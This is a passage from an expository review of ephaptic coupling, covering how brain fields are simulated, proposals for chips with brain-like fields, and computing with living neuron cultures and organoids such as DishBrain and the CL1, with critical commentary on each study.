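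A rough calculation suggests how much closer spiking organic neurons would have to be. Most of the current in such a neuron runs through polymer and wires, and only the part that charges a channel crosses the liquid. Suppose this part is half a microampere, which is plausible for a channel the size of those Sarkar and colleagues used, and that it spreads through salt water above a sheet of glass. At 100 micrometres it would change the potential by about 0.8 millivolts, so two or three neighbours firing together could produce the 1 to 2 millivolts that affected Sarkar's neuron at its threshold. At 5 millimetres, the spacing of the 2017 array, each neighbour would contribute only 16 microvolts. The gate would weaken the effect further by drawing the current back out of the liquid nearby.

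Organic neurons can already be small enough for the closer spacing. Prudnikov and colleagues list an earlier design that occupies about 180 square micrometres, roughly the area of a biological neuron's cell body. But a smaller channel would drive less current through the liquid, so more organic neurons would have to fire together to have the same effect.

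## Calculating the field in software

A computer can represent the fluid around neurons as a set of numbers, with no physical liquid or grid. The modeller can choose how well the fluid conducts, how close together the cells lie, and whether the field acts on them.

### Why the usual shortcut leaves out feedback

The usual method runs the neurons first and calculates the field afterwards, which modellers call an open-loop calculation. It can predict what an electrode would record, but it cannot show an ephaptic effect, because every spike has happened before the program calculates the field.

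*Field closure, ice neurons, and when a dendrite is a motif* (2026) calls two-way coupling "field closure" and measures it with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is positive, the field acts on a boundary that also contributes to the field, as a neuron's membrane does. When *γ* is zero, the field acts on the boundary, but the boundary contributes nothing to the field. An open-loop simulation is also one-way, but in the opposite direction, because the neurons produce a field that never acts on them.

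### Adding a field term to each neuron

One way to close the loop is to add a term to the equations of an ordinary neuron model. Shifman and Lewis (2019), in *ELFENN*, describe a toolbox that does this for neurons divided into short compartments. For compartment *i*, connected to compartment *j* of the same cell, the equation is

*C* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*I*ᵢₒₙ + (*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)/*R* + (*U*ⱼ − *U*ᵢ)/*R*

*V* is the membrane voltage, *U* the potential just outside the compartment, *C* the membrane's capacitance, *I*ᵢₒₙ the current through its channels and *R* the resistance inside the cell between the two compartments. The last term is the ephaptic current, a stepwise version of the one Goldwyn and Rinzel added to cable theory.

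*U* depends on the membrane currents of all the cells, and those currents depend on *U*, so ELFENN solves for both together, shortening the time step until they agree. With the feedback switched off, its spike times differed from those of a standard program by only 10 to 20 microseconds. This comparison checks the parts of the program, but not the coupling.

The quadratic integrate-and-fire model with ephapticity (QIF-E) is much simpler. It represents each neuron as a sphere with one voltage, and gives neuron *i* the ephaptic term

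−Σ *c*ᵢⱼ(*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other neurons and the weight *c*ᵢⱼ falls with distance. *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model* reports that spikes preferred a phase of the rhythm when this term was on but not when it was off.

The QIF-E term always pulls two neurons' voltages together, like a gap junction, and a sphere with a single voltage cannot respond to a field the way a real neuron does. Results from QIF-E are therefore better evidence about weak, widespread gap junctions than about ephaptic coupling.

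### Solving inside, membrane and outside together

ELFENN calculates *U* with formulas that assume a uniform fluid extending without limit, which is a poor description of a narrow gap between two cells. The extracellular-membrane-intracellular (EMI) method avoids this assumption. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, divided two model neurons and the surrounding fluid into a three-dimensional mesh and solved for the potential throughout. Inside each cell, and in the fluid, the potential *u* obeys

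∇·(*σ*∇*u*) = 0

where *σ* is the conductivity. This means that no current appears or disappears along the way. At the membrane, the current leaving the cell equals the current entering the fluid, and whatever the ion channels do not carry charges the membrane:

*C* ∂*v*/∂*t* = *I*ₘ − *I*ᵢₒₙ

Here *v* is the inside potential minus the outside potential, and *I*ₘ is the total current through the membrane.

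Jæger and Tveito first simulated a pair of Purkinje cells, which in this model fire about 32 times a second without any input. They bent the axons towards each other until the segments where spikes begin were 1 micrometre apart, and started one cell 5 milliseconds ahead of the other. No synapses or gap junctions connected the cells, but after about 8 seconds they fired in sync. With a gap of 5 micrometres, their spikes settled about 1.2 milliseconds apart, and with 10 micrometres, about 1.8 milliseconds.

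Lowering the fluid's conductivity from its normal 0.3 siemens per metre made the cells synchronise faster. They took a little over 3 seconds to synchronise at half the normal value, less than one second at a fifth, and about five spikes at a tenth. An open-loop version of the model did not reproduce the synchronisation at this low conductivity, and its neurons fired markedly late.

Each model cell fires about 250 times in eight seconds, so at normal conductivity the field closed the gap by only about 20 microseconds per spike on average. Such small shifts can accumulate because the two cells have the same natural rate. If one fired 1 per cent faster, the cells would drift apart by about 0.3 milliseconds each cycle, about fifteen times the average shift. Living Purkinje cells also receive synaptic input that disturbs their timing.

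*Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* describes a faster way for real Purkinje cells to synchronise. When one cell's field apparently makes a neighbour fire, the neighbour's rhythm restarts from that spike, so the cells' later spikes tend to line up. In Jæger and Tveito's model, a Purkinje cell could make a silenced neighbour fire only when conductivity was a twentieth of normal. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a cell that is about to fire needs a much smaller push than a silenced one.

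The second pair were pyramidal cells from a deep layer of the cortex, again 1 micrometre apart. Jæger and Tveito gave one cell a steady current that barely kept it firing. As they made its neighbour fire faster, the interval they measured between two of the first cell's spikes grew by several milliseconds. This effect was large because the cell was so close to its threshold. With slightly less current, the cell did not fire, and its neighbour's spikes changed the potential outside it by only about 0.2 millivolts. They had to cut the conductivity fiftyfold to make the cell fire.

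Jæger and Tveito conclude that ephaptic coupling in healthy tissue is more likely to adjust the timing of spikes than to trigger them. Their model supports this for cells with idealised shapes that almost touch, but they did not test the field of a large population.

### Larger groups of neurons

*Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* simulated 100 parallel touch fibres, each a metre long. In the main simulations, some fibres carried regular trains of spikes and others irregular ones. With ephaptic coupling, spikes bunched together more as they travelled, while without it the bunching was weaker and hardly grew. Coupling had little effect when all the fibres fired irregularly. Bunching also did not grow when the fibres' diameters varied between 2 and 3 micrometres, because spikes travel faster in thicker fibres. Repeating the main simulations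 with 1,000 fibres gave similar results.

The effect was modest, and a second measure, how strongly the spikes of all the fibres together favoured one phase of a 15-millisecond cycle, was broadly similar with and without coupling. The spike trains were also partly aligned from the start because of how the program generated them. The simulated fibres conducted spikes slowly. Spikes took about 0.3 seconds to travel the metre in fibres 1 micrometre thick, whereas touch signals in a person's arm travel at tens of metres per second.

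Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Can ephapticity contribute to the brain complexity?*, used QIF-E to test whether ephaptic coupling makes a network's activity more complex. Most of their networks had 100 neurons, each with synapses to about four others. They averaged the voltages of all the neurons into one signal and measured how hard it was to predict. To do this, they counted how often two stretches of the signal that matched at two successive points also matched at the next, and repeated the count after averaging the signal over longer and longer windows. Adding the ephaptic term raised this measure of complexity by 7 to 13 per cent, although they estimate that the term is about 1,000 times weaker than the synapses.

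The rise appeared when the synapses were weak, vanished at an intermediate strength and became a fall when they were strong. In a network of 200 neurons, it also vanished when each neuron had twelve synaptic neighbours instead of four.

Besides using a term that behaves like a gap junction, the model exaggerates the field's reach. Cunha and colleagues write that the field weakens with the square of distance, but their weights are inversely proportional to distance itself. In a ring of 100 neurons, this means the two nearest neighbours supply only about a fifth of the total weight acting on a neuron, compared with about three-fifths under an inverse-square rule. Shuffling the weights between pairs of neurons would be a useful control. If complexity rose just as much with shuffled weights, the field's spatial pattern would not explain the increase.

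None of these simulations tests the claim in the title of Situational Intelligence's *Ephaptic coupling improves the neural population code* (2026), because a less predictable or more synchronised signal does not necessarily carry more information about the world. A test would present a network with many stimuli and compare how accurately they could be identified from its joint activity with the coupling on and off. The coupling could raise or lower accuracy, since a field that aligns spikes can make a signal easier to detect but can also give many neurons the same error.

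### What the extra term costs

In a network of *N* neurons, an all-to-all term requires *N*(*N* − 1) calculations at each time step. This is a trivial 9,900 for the 100 neurons in QIF-E, but about a trillion for a million neurons. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating one second of activity in the larger network would take about 10¹⁶ pairwise calculations. Synapses require far less computation because a program only has to update them when a neuron fires. If each of the million neurons had 10,000 synapses and fired once a second, the synapses would need about 10¹⁰ updates, a million times fewer. Dividing each neuron into ten compartments would multiply the number of calculations for the field term by a hundred.

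Several methods reduce this cost:

- **One shared potential.** The touch-fibre simulation adds up the contributions of all the fibres once and applies the result to each of them. Ten times as many fibres then take about ten times the work, not a hundred times. But every fibre affects every other regardless of how far apart they are, which is reasonable only in a thin bundle.
- **A cut-off distance.** In a flat sheet of upright dipoles, the number of cells at distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*, while the field of each shrinks with *r*³. If all the cells are active together, doubling the cut-off halves the contribution that the program leaves out.
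- **A Fourier transform.** If the neurons are evenly spaced and the weights depend only on distance, this method gives the same sums with far less work. For 4,096 neurons it takes roughly half a million operations instead of 17 million.
- **A grid.** The program can add each neuron's current to the nearest grid point and solve for the potential at all the points together. With a good solver, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of points.

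beim Graben and Rodrigues (2013), in *Coupling continuous neural networks to the electromagnetic field in nervous tissue*, go further and replace individual neurons with continuous layers of activity. The cost then depends on how finely the program divides the layers, not on how many neurons they represent. They derived the equations for such a model but left solving them to later work.

EMI is among the most computationally demanding methods. Jæger and Tveito needed 5 million time steps to simulate 50 seconds of activity in two Purkinje cells. For a large network, a practical compromise would be to calculate the population's field on a grid and use EMI only where cells nearly touch.

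### Is a computed field enough?

As far as anyone has shown, the brain's field influences neurons only by shifting their membrane voltages. A functionalist can therefore argue that a program that calculated those shifts accurately would change the timing of the same spikes by the same amounts. A simulated person would then remember, decide and speak as the original would, and describe their experiences in the same way. The computed potential also has causal effects, because the physical memory states that represent it help determine the states that represent the next spikes.

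The faster methods raise a problem for this view. A pairwise sum and a Fourier transform give the same potentials by different steps. Each number in the pairwise sum represents one neuron's influence on another, while each number in the Fourier transform represents a wave across the whole network. A functionalist who cares only about how neurons affect each other can ignore this difference, but one who thinks experience depends on finer causal detail has to say which program has the right detail.

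Field theorists can accept that the program would behave correctly and still deny that it has the right kind of field. A number representing one volt per metre doesn't create a field of that strength, just as Searle's simulated stomach doesn't digest a pizza. The computer has real fields, but they depend on its wiring and on where it stores its data. It may store the data for two neighbouring simulated neurons in separate memory chips. Moving that data to other addresses would change the machine's physical field without changing the computed one.

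Timing strengthens the field theorist's case. A processor may calculate the potential at one place after another, and take an hour to simulate one second. McFadden argues that a conscious field has to combine its information at a single moment, which a simulation need not do. A functionalist would reply that the order and speed of the steps make no difference to the simulated person, who could not notice them.

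Measurements of ephaptic coupling can show how much a simulation has to include. If a model without the field term matched living tissue as well as one with it, functionalists could leave the term out, and the field would lack the influence on neurons that McFadden's theory requires. If the term clearly improved the match, programmers would have to keep it. Such comparisons should use measured fields. In *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, Pinotsis and Miller (2026) attribute some of the trial-to-trial variation in cortical rhythms to ephaptic effects, but they again modeled the field near the recorded cortex.

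Measuring the coupling's strength cannot show whether calculating its effects is enough for experience. Changing the field in someone's brain would not show this either, for the same reason that limits Pockett's proposed experiment with clicks. The person's report would change only if their spikes changed too, and a functionalist could then attribute the difference to the spikes.

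## Proposals for chips with brain-like fields

If a simulated field is not enough for experience, a conscious machine would need hardware that produces a real one. Colin Hales, Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett have each proposed a way to build such hardware, and another group has listed questions that any such machine would raise. Nobody appears to have reported a working chip, but simple calculations show which parts of the proposals are practical.

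### Hales's artificial membrane

In *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, Hales proposes making brain tissue out of inorganic material. A neuromorphic chip implements a model of a neuron, whereas a "neuromimetic" chip would contain no model. Its artificial membranes would produce the same kind of quasi-static fields as living ones, and these fields would help the chip function. A large enough version should also produce a signal like an EEG.

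Hales and Ericson describe how engineers could make such a chip. They would use Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, to calculate the fields of a proposed design, then send the design to a chip foundry. The finished chip would physically produce the fields. Hales and Ericson say that the finest details of the brain's fields are about 5 nanometres across, roughly the thickness of a membrane, and that foundries now routinely work at that scale. This is optimistic, because "5-nanometre" is a trade name for a manufacturing process in which the closest wires are typically about 30 nanometres apart. Chips also consist of flat layers, whereas membranes fold and branch in three dimensions.

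So far Hales has built greatly enlarged pieces of membrane. *Neuromorphic Chips*, a mailing-list post (Hales, 2022), described work on a patch more than 50,000 times natural size, with a single artificial ion channel in the middle. A later podcast by the philosopher Tam Hunt, *Can computers ever be conscious?*, features a copper and plastic patch 20,000 times natural size. This patch has no ion channel because Hales built it only to test leakage and capacitance.

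A scale model can reproduce the shape of a field, because the equations for quasi-static fields work the same way at any size, but it cannot match both the voltage and the field strength. At 20,000 times natural size, a membrane is about 0.1 millimetres thick. A living neuron's resting voltage of 70 millivolts would produce a field of 700 volts per metre across it. Matching the ten million volts per metre in a real membrane would take about 1,000 volts.

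In 2022, Hales expected his patch to settle the argument by the end of the year. In December 2024, he was still writing that no inorganic replica of the brain's physics existed. He told Hunt that he would never have enough money to produce a commercial chip within five years.

Other engineers have copied part of the membrane's physics. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* describes a device in which silver ions move through an oxide and generate an electrical pulse. The device is closer to a living neuron than a circuit that moves only electrons, but the movement of ions inside each device does not by itself create a field shared by a group of devices.

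The EEG-like signal would be easier to achieve than the rest of Hales's plan. If one square centimetre of chip in a conducting gel had the dipole strength of synchronised cortex, 0.5 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre, the potential two centimetres away would be about 30 microvolts, which is typical of an EEG. But chip circuitry is only about 10 micrometres thick, while the sinks and sources in cortex can be a millimetre apart. Upright dipoles on the chip would therefore need 100 times as much current, and the field between their ends would be about 170 volts per metre instead of 1.7. A chip that matched the brain's signal from a distance would therefore have a very different field inside. The signal also would not show that the field affected the chip's neurons, since two electrodes playing back a recording could produce the same signal.

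### McFadden's three layers

McFadden proposes adding a field to a conventional computer. He calls his design in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* "very sketchy", and it is a list of possible parts rather than a circuit:

| Layer | Purpose | Suggested parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Runs ordinary programs and neural networks, and generates the field | Programmable chips, AI processors, circuits with field sensors |
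| Field | Combines signals by interference | Resonators, waveguides, antennas |
| Interaction | Lets the field change what the logic does | Field-sensitive transistors, magnetic devices, nanoscale field detectors |

The parts in the field layer work with travelling electromagnetic waves, which the brain does not use. For one wavelength to fit across a centimetre-wide chip, a signal in the chip's glass-like insulation needs a frequency of about 15 gigahertz, 150 million times the usual upper limit for brain rhythms. A resonator also keeps ringing after its source stops, so it can combine a new signal with an earlier one. This would give the field in McFadden's machine a kind of memory. The brain's field lacks this memory because it is quasi-static and disappears with the currents that produce it, although McFadden thinks it also combines new signals with earlier ones.

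The interaction layer is the hardest part, because ordinary logic gates remove small disturbances. An engineer could hold the gates close to their switching point so that a weak field could flip them, but random noise would then flip them too. Alternatively, a sensor could measure the field and pass the result to the logic as a number. That would work, but the logic would behave the same way if the number came from a calculation instead.

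McFadden recognises several of these difficulties. He expects such a machine to need shielding and error correction, and says there is no established way to train one. He also suggests that fields might help explain why a brain runs on about 20 watts while the Fugaku supercomputer uses about 28 megawatts. But the brain and the supercomputer do different work, and he gives no measurement linking the brain's efficiency to its field.

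McFadden suggests evolving the circuits instead of designing them, and cites a 1990s experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings, and bred settings over thousands of generations until the chip could tell two tones apart. Some cells in the final circuit had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them affected the result. McFadden interprets this as field coupling, but the experiment did not establish the physical cause, which could also have been shared power supply lines.

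### Pockett's pattern

In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, Pockett proposes producing the conscious pattern directly, without a computer. Two projects could run at the same time, one to measure the patterns in living people and the other to generate the same patterns with hardware. The measurements would use a three-dimensional grid of electrodes less than a millimetre from the synapses involved. For the hardware, she suggests either recreating the brain's anatomy in silicon, which she considers formidably complex, or crossing several beams of radiation so that they interfere at a distance.

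Interfering beams could not make the pattern Pockett describes. The bright bands where beams interfere are at least half a wavelength apart. Bands half a millimetre apart, fine enough to begin to resemble layers of cortex, would need a frequency of at least 300 gigahertz in air, but the fields she describes vary between 1 and 100 times a second. Combining beams of slightly different frequencies could make the brightness rise and fall slowly, but the field would still reverse hundreds of billions of times a second. Bands of brightness also could not reproduce the negative and positive layers in her pattern, because brightness has no sign.

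Slow fields from distant electrodes would not work either. In a uniform conductor with no current sources inside it, the potential cannot have a peak or a trough away from the edges. A stack of negative and positive layers therefore needs sources within the stack.

The easiest way to produce brain-like fields would be to put small electrodes throughout a block of conducting gel. A block the size of a small patch of auditory cortex, 5 by 5 by 2.5 millimetres, would need about 4,000 electrodes spaced a quarter of a millimetre apart. Each would supply or remove a small current according to a recording from someone who had heard a click. The device would be difficult to build but requires no new physics, and the measurements would be harder to obtain.

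### What counts as a strong field on a chip?

Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, offer a checklist instead of a design. They list seven matters that a theory must settle before anyone can use it to build or assess a conscious machine:

- the minimum condition for any experience
- what makes an experience more complex
- where one experience ends and another begins
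- how information crosses that boundary
- what determines the content of the experience
- what actions the conscious system can take
- what kind of moral agent it might become

A search in August 2025 found 21 field theories. Each was scored from 0 to 5 on how much detail it gives about each topic, not on how likely it is to be true. Pockett's theory received the only 4, for its account of how information becomes conscious, and no theory scored above 1 on moral agency. None of the theories gives an engineer a complete specification.

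McFadden's theory shows why brain measurements are hard to apply to machines. In his account, a conscious field must be strong enough to influence neurons, and Percy and colleagues put that strength at 2 to 4 volts per metre. On an ordinary processor, a difference of 0.8 volts between two wires 100 nanometres apart produces a field of 8 million volts per metre, so every laptop would exceed the threshold by a factor of millions.

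Percy and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the field affects any component that influences the machine's output. This is a better test, but a mixed-signal chip would pass it to some small degree if a stray voltage from crosstalk moved one spike. McFadden also requires the field to contain complex information, which might exclude crosstalk, but Percy and colleagues point out that he has not said how to measure the complexity. They mention several possible measures, including how varied the field is across space and how hard it is to predict over time.

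A researcher would need a map of the chip's field to apply any of these measures. Percy and colleagues propose measuring all three components of both the electric and magnetic fields at many points, or calculating them from the circuit diagram. A flat slice through a one-centimetre chip has a trillion points at a resolution of 10 nanometres. Simulating a millisecond of the electromagnetic waves at that resolution would also take about 5 × 10¹³ time steps. A quasi-static calculation would avoid most of those steps, so a detailed map of a small block of slow analog circuits is more realistic.

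The group also names hardware relevant to particular theories. For McFadden's, it lists neuromorphic computers and machines that calculate with waves. For Operational Architectonics, a theory that identifies experience with nested local fields from synchronised groups of neurons, it suggests brain simulations on analog neurons, citing BrainScaleS-2. That suggestion is doubtful because the neurons on BrainScaleS-2 communicate through wires and digital messages, so two groups of neurons could fire in synchrony without producing nested fields like those in a brain.

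### Would a silicon neuron respond to a brain-sized signal?

Ordinary transistors are sensitive enough to respond to voltages as small as those that brain fields produce in neurons. In many analog neurons, a transistor's current depends exponentially on its gate voltage, *V*:

*I* ∝ exp(*κ*g*V*/*U*ₜ)

Here *κ*g, about 0.7, measures how well the gate controls the current, and *U*ₜ is a voltage set by temperature, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. A 0.2-millivolt change at the gate alters the current by about 0.5 per cent, and a 5-millivolt change alters it by about 14 per cent.

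Suppose a steady current makes a silicon neuron fire every 100 milliseconds, and a slow field produces a 0.2-millivolt shift that raises the current by 0.5 per cent for the whole interval. The next spike comes about half a millisecond early. In a living neuron with a slowly rising voltage, the same shift can move a spike by 2 milliseconds. The silicon neuron needs a shift of about 0.75 millivolts to match this, so an amplifier would have to multiply the signal by only about four.

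Random noise is manageable on a chip that runs at the brain's speed. An electrode with a resistance of one megohm produces about 1.3 microvolts of thermal noise over a range of 100 hertz, far less than the 200-microvolt signal. Small transistors add more noise at low frequencies, but circuits that record from the brain already detect signals smaller than 200 microvolts. On a chip that runs 1,000 times faster than the brain, the same rhythms span a frequency range 1,000 times wider, which raises the thermal noise to about 40 microvolts. A slower chip is a better choice because this noise is a fifth of the signal.

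Differences between transistors are a bigger problem. Two small transistors of the same design often differ by several millivolts, and warming a transistor by a tenth of a degree can have as much effect as the field. A neuron should therefore compare the potentials at two points with a matched pair of transistors, which warming affects almost equally. Calibration can remove the fixed difference between them. Crosstalk can be larger than the signal, but most of it comes in brief pulses that a filter can remove.

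### A conducting layer above the chip

The neurons also need something to carry the field. Engineers could cover the chip with a thin layer of gel and give each neuron two contacts, one to draw current from the gel and the other to return it. Unlike a resistive grid on the chip, the gel would carry ions, as brain tissue does.

Suppose a long row of neurons lies side by side, 20 micrometres apart, under gel that conducts as well as grey matter. Each neuron passes one nanoampere between two contacts 100 micrometres apart. If the gel is 10 micrometres thick and all the neurons are active together, the potential difference between each neuron's contacts is about 1.7 millivolts. Applied to a transistor's gate without an amplifier, that difference would change the transistor's current by nearly 5 per cent. Under a deep layer of the same gel, the difference would be only about 0.3 millivolts, because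 the current could spread upwards.

The contacts would be harder to make than the gel, because charge builds up on bare metal. On a smooth metal contact 10 micrometres wide, a current of one nanoampere flowing in one direction for 50 milliseconds would produce about 3 volts, enough to break down water. A coating of PEDOT:PSS, a polymer used in many electrolyte-based devices, can hold about 100 times as much charge and would keep the voltage near 0.03 volts.

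All the neurons would need to point the same way, or their contributions to the field would largely cancel. This is simple to arrange on a chip, but software could no longer assign a simulated neuron to any free circuit, because the circuit's location would affect the computation.

### How such a chip could learn

Training would be easier in gel than McFadden's doubts suggest. Gel responds almost linearly, so engineers could measure how much each neuron's current changes the potential at every other neuron and include those measurements in a software model of the chip. Standard training methods could then use the model to estimate how a small adjustment would affect the output.

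However, a field would have far fewer adjustable settings than an ordinary neural network, which with 10,000 neurons can have about 100 million one-way connections, each with its own weight. In a field, distance and orientation fix the relative strengths of the connections. Engineers could adjust only how much current each neuron puts into the gel and how strongly it responds to the potential, a total of 20,000 settings. The field would therefore be better suited to a simple job, such as synchronizing nearby neurons, while synapses stored most of what the network learned.

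### Three different goals

"Brain-like field" can mean three things, and each requires a different design:

| What should match the brain | What the design has to do | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on spike timing | Move the right spikes by the right amounts, by any method | Functionalists, if fields matter to how the brain works |
| The geometry of the field | Produce a real potential with the same shape, though perhaps at another size | Pockett, who also sets a minimum strength |
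| The strength and scale of the field | Match the field from the membrane upwards, at natural size | Hales |

McFadden's requirements fall between the first two rows. His theory requires a real field that combines information and affects the circuits, but if the field's strength is measured relative to the machine's own components, it need not have the brain's shape or voltage. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't require the same geometry, because the features they consider important survive stretching and bending. Godfrey-Smith's view requires real rhythms but not a shared field.

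The goals of matching the brain's field strength and matching the field's effect on spike timing also conflict. A field of one volt per metre produces a difference of one millivolt along a millimetre-long pyramidal cell, but only 0.01 millivolts between contacts 10 micrometres apart on a chip, which changes a transistor's current by about 0.03 per cent. To keep the same field strength, an engineer would have to make the silicon neurons as long as living ones or amplify the signal 100 times. If only spike timing mattered, the engineer could make the field 100 times stronger instead.

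Speed causes a similar conflict. A chip could run 1,000 times faster than a brain and keep the same field geometry, because quasi-static fields follow their currents almost instantly. But a 40-hertz rhythm would then run at 40 kilohertz, far outside the frequency range for which Pockett estimated her minimum field strength. She would have to decide whether that range applies to every conscious field or only to fields in brains.

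## Computing with living neurons and organoids

Living neurons already have membranes, fluid and electric fields, so engineers who compute with them do not have to imitate these. A biohybrid computer joins living neurons to electronics, usually through a microelectrode array, a plate with dozens to thousands of tiny electrodes on its surface. The neurons grow on the plate in a shallow bath of nutrient fluid, either as a flat culture one cell thick or as an organoid, a small lab-grown clump of brain-like tissue.

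These systems all work in roughly the same way. Software turns an input into electrical pulses and sends them through some of the electrodes. The neurons respond with spikes, which other electrodes detect as brief changes in the extracellular potential. The software then counts the spikes and converts the counts into an output, such as a move in a game. In some systems it also sends feedback pulses that depend on whether the move was good.

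### DishBrain

The best-known example is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues taught to play the video game *Pong* (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They grew about 800,000 mouse neurons or a million human cells on each electrode array. They signalled the ball's position to the culture by varying which of eight electrodes pulsed and how fast, between 4 and 40 hertz. Activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses, and after a miss the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

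With both mouse and human cells, rallies were longer in the next fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five. Rallies did not lengthen in arrays without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, or in simulations driven by random noise. Feedback was essential, because cultures that received only the ball's position did not improve.

The effect is less certain than the reported p-value makes it look. For the human cells' improvement, that value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is possible only if the test counted all 138 sessions as independent, but they came from just 11 cultures. The human cultures also started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start, although by the end they did better than every control group. They seemed to relearn the game in each session. In the paper's title, "sentience" means only that the cells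 responded adaptively to sensory input, not that they felt anything.

### Brainoware and FinalSpark

Brainoware (2023), built by Hongwei Cai and colleagues, uses a human brain organoid as a reservoir. In reservoir computing, a complicated physical system turns each input into a rich pattern of activity, and a simple program learns to read the pattern. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports 78 per cent accuracy in speech recognition and a score of 0.82 in predicting a chaotic equation. According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, speech accuracy was about 51 per cent before training. The same review's main criticism is that a flat, rigid array reaches only the neurons at the organoid's surface, so most of the tissue is out of contact with the computer. A conventional program makes the final speech classification from the organoid's firing rates.

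The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids over the internet. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, describe organoids that can live for more than 100 days under constant recording. *Biocomputing* reports that nine universities have had free access. One recent project on the platform, *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, used organoids about half a millimetre wide, each with eight electrodes, which can sample only a tiny fraction of the cells. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports accuracy of up to 83 per cent when the experimenters combined several organoids.

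### The CL1 in late 2026

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells a self-contained unit called the CL1 for $35,000 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*). The company also offers remote access to the units through *Cortical Cloud*.

In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe report the most thorough test so far. They used 26 cultures on 60-electrode arrays, and each mixed culture of cortical and hippocampal cells had 200,000 neurons. The culture had to steer a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid towards food. A sensor indicated whether the smell was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and the culture could move the agent forward or turn it left or right.

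Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 ways of encoding the input over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1 per cent of encodings, the culture chose the correct move 39 per cent of the time in the first round and 53 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent by chance. With the best 10 per cent, it improved from 35 to 42 per cent. Because they picked these encodings by their scores, luck probably accounts for some of the advantage, but encodings chosen in one group of cultures also produced learning in others.

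The cultures scored 18 to 25 per cent higher than a small artificial neural network after the same number of steps. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. This is a fair comparison of how much each learned from limited experience, but a conventional program could do the task very easily by going forward if the smell is ahead and otherwise turning towards it.

By late 2026 Cortical Labs had moved on to larger installations and a physical robot. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes a robot dog that neurons steered towards a target on a simple map, and notes that the technology is still neither fast nor efficient. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports on HIVE, which connects 15 CL1 units. A rack of 20 units has been running at the National University of Singapore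 since August. *The Biological Data Center* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives about 200,000 neurons per unit, or 4 million in all, and notes that no published benchmark supports the claims of low energy use. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) gives 16 million neurons for the rack. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because 16 million would mean 800,000 neurons per unit, which is DishBrain's figure.

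### Printed circuits of one to four neurons

None of these systems was built to study the neurons' own electric fields, but a group led from the University of Bonn has built much smaller circuits for that purpose. In *Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision*, Striebel, Habibey and colleagues (2025) made human neurons from stem cells, picked them up one at a time with a glass pipette and dropped each into its own well in a thin silicone scaffold. Channels 5 micrometres high and 30 wide guided the axons of up to four neurons out of the wells, brought them together and led them in one direction past a row of electrodes. In each circuit, the axons therefore ran separately along one stretch and in a bundle along another.

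If axons affect each other through their fields, theory predicts that spikes travelling together will slow down. Axons that fire together share the return path for their currents through the fluid, which raises the resistance each one faces.

The printed circuits fitted the prediction in several ways:

- Spikes travelled more slowly in circuits of two to four neurons than in circuits with one, and slowest of all in channels filled by larger populations.
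- Within a circuit, spikes were slower where the axons were bundled than where they ran separately.
- In two circuits that the team followed for weeks, spikes sped up as neurons died.
- In another circuit, spikes slowed between days 14 and 31 as the axons gathered into a bundle, and sped up again after two of the four neurons died.

The last result is hard to explain by axon maturation, because steady maturation would not normally slow spikes and then speed them up again.

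Striebel and colleagues then tested whether synapses could explain the slowing. Drugs that block the receptors at excitatory synapses did not significantly change the speed, and neither did carbenoxolone, which blocks gap junctions. But they washed out the first drugs before adding carbenoxolone, so one route was always open. Blocking both at once would have been a better test.

Activity at different electrodes also became more synchronized as the number of neurons increased, and bursts of spikes became more frequent. Burst rates still rose with the number of neurons under either kind of blocker. The number of spikes produced by electrical stimulation grew more than proportionally with the number of neurons, which the paper interprets as a lower threshold for firing in larger circuits.

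These results are weaker evidence for ephaptic coupling than the slowing is. The electrodes in the shared channel picked up spikes from every axon, and the team's software could not match each spike to the neuron that produced it. Adding neurons would therefore produce more bursts at an electrode even if the neurons did not affect each other, because the paper defines a burst as any three spikes in quick succession.

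### Ions or fields?

Active axons also release potassium, which could build up in a narrow channel and slow later spikes. Striebel and colleagues think this is unlikely. The neurons fired fewer than six times a second on average, and four axons, each a micrometre thick, would fill only about 2 per cent of the channel. The rest is fluid, in which ions can spread out quickly. They also cite earlier work in which more axons and more bursts did not slow conduction in similar channels. Even so, they ask for future designs that separate the two explanations more directly.

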